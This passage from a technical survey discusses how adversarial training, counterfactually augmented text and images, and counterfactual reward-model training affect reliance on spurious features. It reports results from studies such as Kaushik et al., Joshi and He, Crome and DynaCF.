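Adversarial training makes a network rely less on the features in the first column and more on those in the second. This helps if the network was using the camera pattern. If it was using the feathers, it may then rely more on the bill, the background or both.

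The theory in Ilyas and colleagues' paper already has this consequence. They analyse two classes that form bell curves with the same spread, and show that robust training treats the data as more spread out than they are. If a feature's true variance is s, the classifier acts as though it were

s/2 + k + √(ks + s²/4)

where k grows with the size of the attack, at least for small attacks. Suppose the background has a class average of 1 and a variance of 1, and feather detail has an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. A classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance. With ordinary training, the feathers contribute four times as much as the background to the average score. With k = 0.25, they contribute about a fifth as much. Nothing in the formula depends on which feature is core.

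Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that imperceptible changes affect only style. An imperceptible change doesn't alter the correct label, but it can still disrupt how the network detects a core feature, such as the feathers. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features in their experiments may differ from the ones that earlier researchers blamed for adversarial vulnerability. The causal defences were also tested mainly for accuracy under small attacks, while the 20 networks in the background tests had only standard adversarial training. These results therefore don't show whether the causal defences make a network rely less on backgrounds.

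One possible remedy is to change what the attacker may do. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use one perturbation for all the images in a training domain, such as photographs taken on grass. For small changes, ordinary adversarial training adds a penalty proportional to

average of ‖gradient for each image‖

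while theirs is proportional to

‖average gradient across the domain‖

If brightening a pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it equally on another, the two effects add up in the first penalty but cancel in the second. The shared perturbation therefore targets patterns that affect many images in the same way. Xin and colleagues expect these patterns to include common backgrounds, because the objects differ more from image to image.

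Networks were trained on images whose backgrounds matched the object's class, then tested on images with random backgrounds. They scored 71.9% with ordinary training and 72.6% with the shared perturbation, a small gain of 0.7 points. The method still depends on the background being the feature that the images share. If the images also share a core feature, such as the shape of a bill, the same perturbation can target that too.

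## Counterfactual examples compared with pseudo-labels and adversarial ones

Creating a counterfactual example requires distinguishing core features from spurious ones, because someone has to choose which factor to change and keep everything else the same. Pseudo-labelling and adversarial perturbation do not make this distinction.

Suppose a film review has a label y, the reviewer's opinion, and a spurious factor z, the film's genre. A label-flipped example is the review as it would have been with a different opinion and the same genre, so it gets a new label y′. A factor-changed example is the review as it would have been with a different genre z′ and the same opinion, so it keeps the label y. Sensitivity and invariance tests use the same two kinds of edit, but here the model trains on the edited texts. Adding either kind to the training data weakens the correlation between y and z in that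 data.

### One film review in five versions

Suppose a classifier's training set has 100 reviews of horror films, 70 of them negative, and 100 reviews of romantic films, 70 of them positive. One of the negative reviews is "This horror film was boring", in which "boring" is a core word and "horror" is a spurious one. The last column shows what share of horror reviews would be labelled negative if the training set gained one such version of every review.

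| Version | Text | Label | Horror reviews labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | This horror film was boring. | Negative | 70% |
| Pseudo-labelled | The same text, with no recorded label | The classifier's own prediction | 70% if it is always right, 85% if it goes by genre |
| Adversarial | This horror film was tedious. | Negative | 70% |
| Label-flipped | This horror film was gripping. | Positive | 50% |
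| Factor-changed | This romantic film was boring. | Negative | 50% |
| Badly edited | This romantic film was boring. | Positive | 70% |

If the pseudo-labelled reviews have the same mix of opinions as the originals, they can't weaken the link between genre and label, even if every pseudo-label is correct. The adversarial version teaches the classifier that "tedious" is as negative as "boring", but leaves the negative weight on "horror" unchanged. Both counterfactual versions make the genre useless for prediction. The label-flipped one also teaches the classifier what separates a positive review from a negative one, and the factor-changed one teaches it that "boring" is negative whatever the genre.

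The badly edited version has the same text as the factor-changed one but the wrong label, because the editor changed the genre instead of the opinion. If every edit made this mistake, "boring" would appear equally often with both labels and no longer help predict the label, while "horror" would keep its full weight.

An adversarial attack could also produce the version with the changed factor. If a classifier relies on genre, replacing "horror" with "romantic" may raise its error more than any other swap. But HotFlip requires a replacement word to have a similar meaning, which would probably exclude this swap.

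### Reviews rewritten by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label applied. They sampled 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, and asked workers to keep the text coherent and change no more than necessary. Some workers replaced adjectives, while others added sarcasm or changed the star rating. The final training set had 1,707 original reviews and one rewritten version of each.

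The table gives accuracy on separate original and rewritten test reviews. The linear classifier uses only word frequencies, and BERT is a neural network already trained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
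| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The last two rows are the controlled comparison because their training sets are the same size. Training with rewritten reviews lowered each classifier's score on the original test set by less than 2 points. On the rewritten test set, it raised the linear classifier's score by 33 points and BERT's by 9.

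Linear classifiers trained on either set alone gave large weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic". Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with each label. Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either opinion, yet a linear classifier trained on it still classified 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly.

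Adding rewritten reviews also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. With training sets of equal size, accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, covering five kinds of classifier tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose from 85.3% to 89.4%. A later test with equal numbers of positive and negative Yelp reviews showed a smaller gain, from 84.3% to 86.6%, but on Twitter BERT's gain grew from 3.6 points to 10.2.

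Workers also rewrote examples for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They changed one sentence at a time to produce each of the other two labels. A model given only the hypothesis should do little better than chance, about 35%. Trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, such a model scored 60.2% on ordinary test pairs. It scored 44.0% when rewritten pairs made up most of a training set of the same size, so the shortcut of relying on the hypothesis alone had become much less useful. BERT, which was given both sentences, lost 4.3 points on ordinary pairs but gained 20 on pairs with a rewritten premise.

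The study cost $10,778, at 65 cents per revision. BERT distinguished rewritten reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time.

### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a linear model to explain why the edits help. A hidden factor z influences both a causal feature x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label:

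x₁ ← z → x₂, with x₁ → y

Suppose every arrow has strength 1 and every variable has its own random variation with variance 1. If x₁ is measured exactly, a regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If x₁ is measured with an error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because x₂ now helps estimate the true x₁. Adding the same amount of noise to x₂ as well changes them to about 0.63 and 0.13. Noise on one feature therefore moves weight to the other. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error.

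Counterfactual editing resembles setting x₁ from outside, which cuts its link to z. The non-causal feature then carries no information about the label, even if x₁ is noisy. The same holds when the label causes the features, as long as the editors change the label and leave everything unrelated to it unchanged.

If the words people edit are causal, replacing them with random words in the training data should lower accuracy most on unfamiliar kinds of review. Replacing all the other words should lower it less there, or even raise it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on film reviews with one set or the other replaced.

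| Classifier | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| Linear | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted. Removing the unedited words did not make BERT more robust on Yelp, but it reduced accuracy less than half as much as replacing the edited words did. This difference is more impressive because reviews contain many more unedited words than edited ones. In the inference experiment, noise on the edited or highlighted words also did far more harm, but those words were often the majority, so the larger loss is less informative.

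Words selected automatically, by a network's attention or gradients, did not show the predicted pattern. Automatic rewriting also did not match the human edits. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% with human rewrites, 80.0% with the same number of ordinary reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with rewrites from four systems that flipped the sentiment automatically.

### Edits cover only the features they change

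Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that a text usually has several core features and an editor may change only one. For example, the premise might be that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor could create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, just as a spurious word would, and the model learns to ignore the number.

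They show this in a linear model with labels of 1 and −1. Each feature follows a bell curve centred on yμ, where y is the label and μ is the feature's average when y is 1. Moving every core feature by −2yμ shifts the centre of its bell curve to that of the opposite class. Training on the originals and these edited copies gives the ideal classifier, with no weight on the spurious features. If the edits move only some of the core features, the core features left unchanged also get no weight.

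In a simple case, the core and spurious features carry equally strong signals in training, and the spurious ones become useless in the test data. A model's error is the average squared difference between its scores and those of the ideal classifier. Without counterfactuals, the error is 0.17. With edits that cover a quarter of the core signal, it is 0.30, because the model ignores the other three quarters. Joshi and He say that edits must cover about 77% of the core signal to match the error without counterfactuals, although solving their equations under the same assumptions gives 50%.

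To test this on real text, they sorted the rewritten inference pairs by type of edit. They then trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Tested on word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
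| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped with the same type of edit but hurt with the other types shown. Training on phrase replacements, a broader kind of edit, transferred better. When the size of the training set was held fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources. The pattern was weaker on a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on word swaps helped with several other types of edit.

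More counterfactuals of the same kind did not solve the problem. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary inference pairs gave better accuracy on other sources than the same number of counterfactual ones. The effect also varied by model. Counterfactual data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on those sources from 73.8% to 70.0% but raised BERT's from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs.

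Feder and colleagues warn in their survey that rewriting can introduce new spurious correlations. In these data, it also strengthened existing ones. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", so negation words became even more closely linked to contradictions than in the original pairs. On test pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on counterfactual data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and implication. Both models scored below 10% on a test designed to expose that shortcut, so the results don't establish which model relied on it more.

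### Cheaper edits and looser ones

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to avoid the cost of human editing. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each word, look for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly the same apart from one listed word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". Keep the word if such a pair exists.
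3. Replace the words kept in step 2 with their antonyms throughout the training texts, and flip the labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the original and altered texts.

Step 2 found 32 words in the film reviews, and people agreed that 27 of them were causal. The next table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on whole reviews.

| Counterfactuals added | Original test reviews | Reviews rewritten by people |
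|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonyms for words found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonyms for 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Rewrites by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Automatic edits based on a list of causal words therefore helped nearly as much on the rewritten reviews as 1,707 human rewrites did, and about 100 words gave most of the benefit. But the automatic edits lowered scores on ordinary reviews by several points, while the human rewrites did not.

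Before training on the altered texts, the classifier's weights were 0.231 for "good" and −0.236 for "movie", so together they tipped "Really good movie" towards negative. After training, the weights were 0.714 and 0.028. Some words were only partly corrected. In a set of book reviews, the weight of "free" moved only from −1.41 to −0.92.

Replacing words with their antonyms also produces bad edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) gives the example of a reviewer who sarcastically calls it "amazing" that a film kept the title of the novel it was based on. Replacing "amazing" with "unimpressive" leaves the review negative, but the method labels it positive.

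Howard and colleagues allowed larger changes to address the lack of variety. They used a language model adapted to write only positive or only negative text, and made it reuse the things mentioned in the original review, such as its plot or actors. One version also kept the review's longest neutral opening. They then trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from film reviews plus 2,203 counterfactuals from each source.

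| Counterfactuals added | Film reviews rewritten by people | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Antonyms | 94.2% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser rewrites with a neutral opening | 94.8% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Human rewrites | 96.1% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The looser rewrites beat antonyms on all four tests, but outside film reviews they were at most 1.5 points better than using no counterfactuals. Larger changes are not always better, since the generated reviews helped less on nearly every test when they were not required to reuse the original's content.

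When Howard and colleagues checked a random sample, only about half of the rewrites with a neutral opening had changed the sentiment. Training on them still helped, even though many of the labels were wrong. However, they warn that text written and labelled automatically may contain artefacts of its own.

### Both kinds of edit on photographs

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, compared both kinds of counterfactual with an adversarial change to the background. They needed to know where the object was in each training photograph. To change the label, they cut out the object, had a generative model fill the hole, and told the classifier that the result was no longer a picture of, say, a dog. With p as the probability of the original class, the added loss is

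−log(1 − p)

Shuffling the background pixels changed the spurious factor while the label stayed the same. The adversarial version altered only the background, using a single gradient step that raised the classifier's error.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-9, the benchmark that moves objects onto other backgrounds.

| Images added to training | Original photographs | Background from a random other class | Background from the next class on the list |
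|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| Object removed | 80.5% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Background shuffled | 83.5% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial background | 82.6% | 51.6% | 47.9% |
| Object removed and background shuffled | 81.2% | 58.2% | 54.2% |

Adversarial perturbation of the background made almost no difference, even though the attack could not alter the object. The classifier seems to need examples in which the background no longer suggests the class, and raising the classifier's error doesn't guarantee that. The quality of the edit also mattered. When Chang and colleagues instead filled the hole with repeated tiles of background, accuracy on random backgrounds fell to 46.5%, lower than with ordinary training. The tiling may have given the classifier a new pattern to use.

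A counterfactual pair can also guide training through the difference between its two members. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney et al., 2020) trains a model so that its gradient with respect to the input aligns with that difference. An adversarial attack follows the model's gradient to perturb an input, whereas this method adjusts the gradient itself to match a change known to affect the label. Teney et al. report better accuracy on test data from other distributions.

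### Perturbations that look like the target class

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, combine the adversarial and counterfactual approaches. They adopt the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which trained a new network on images that fooled the original one, each labelled with the target class. But they search for a more plausible alteration. Given an image x and a target label t, they look for the image x′ that minimises

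‖x′ − x‖² + γ × loss(x′, t) − τ × density(x′, t) + β × (number of values changed)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the original network predict the target class. The third favours images that resemble real examples of that class, according to a separate estimate of how common such images are. The last limits how much of the image changes.

The table gives results for Waterbirds. Every network except the one in the first row was trained on perturbed images with target labels, and all were tested on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

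| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Attack with an ℓ2 limit | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Attack with an ℓ∞ limit | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Small change without the plausibility term | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible change | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The plausible changes raised worst-group accuracy by 11.1 points over standard training, while the other perturbations lowered it. Maps of which pixels influenced the prediction also showed more attention to the bird and less to the background.

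Results on SpuCoAnimals, where large dogs tend to appear outdoors and small dogs indoors, only partly match those on Waterbirds. Average accuracy was 83.1% with standard training, 81.8% with plausible changes, and 78.1% to 79.4% with the other perturbations. Worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with standard training and 56.1% to 57.5% with the other perturbations. Sadiku and colleagues report that plausible changes reduced the harm from spurious correlations here too, but they claim an advantage over standard training only for Waterbirds.

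It isn't clear why the method works. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so an image can become a more plausible waterbird by gaining either a lake or a waterbird's features. Unlike the other perturbations, the plausible version also limits how many values change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility. And 76.1% is well below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reached by training for the worst group, although their method requires group labels and this one doesn't.

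### Language models as editors

Language models can now write the edits, and some systems also use them to decide what to edit. *UNMASK* (2026) has one model propose surface patterns that recur in the training texts but should not matter for the task, each with code that checks for it. A second model later writes counterfactual edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one label and has a language model write examples that pair them with a different label. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into simple statements, changes them to counter several biases at once, and has a language model write a new text from the changed statements.

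Much of the recent work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or have more formatting, it can learn to reward length and formatting, and the language model then learns to write longer, more formatted answers.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that an answer's true quality depends on the question and a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance. Everything else about the answer is spurious. Their method, Crome, asks a language model to name the causal attributes and then adds two kinds of pair to the training data:

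- An answer and a rewritten version that is better or worse on one causal attribute. The reward model should prefer the better one.
- Two answers placed under an unrelated question. Neither is relevant any more, so the reward model should score them equally.

The second kind of pair deals with side effects of the first. If making an answer less accurate also makes it shorter, the rewritten pair alone could teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. The second kind puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. They still differ in length, so the reward model should learn not to reward length alone. The method doesn't need a list of spurious attributes in advance, but it depends on the language model naming the right causal attributes and changing little else.

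Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. The largest gains were 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, so part of the benefit may come from choosing difficult examples.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to weight each original pair, but doesn't train on the edited answers. Simple rules remove surface features such as formatting or wordiness from the preferred answer. The method then measures how much this changes the reward model's margin, which is the gap between its scores for the two answers. If the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A reversed preference lowers the weight further, to a minimum of 0.1.

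The comparison with standard training used the same preference data and starting models. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface features are least reliable, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed.

When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard part, worse than with no weighting. Before a reward model has learned a shortcut, measuring it can't identify which pairs will teach it one, so the method has to keep measuring during training.
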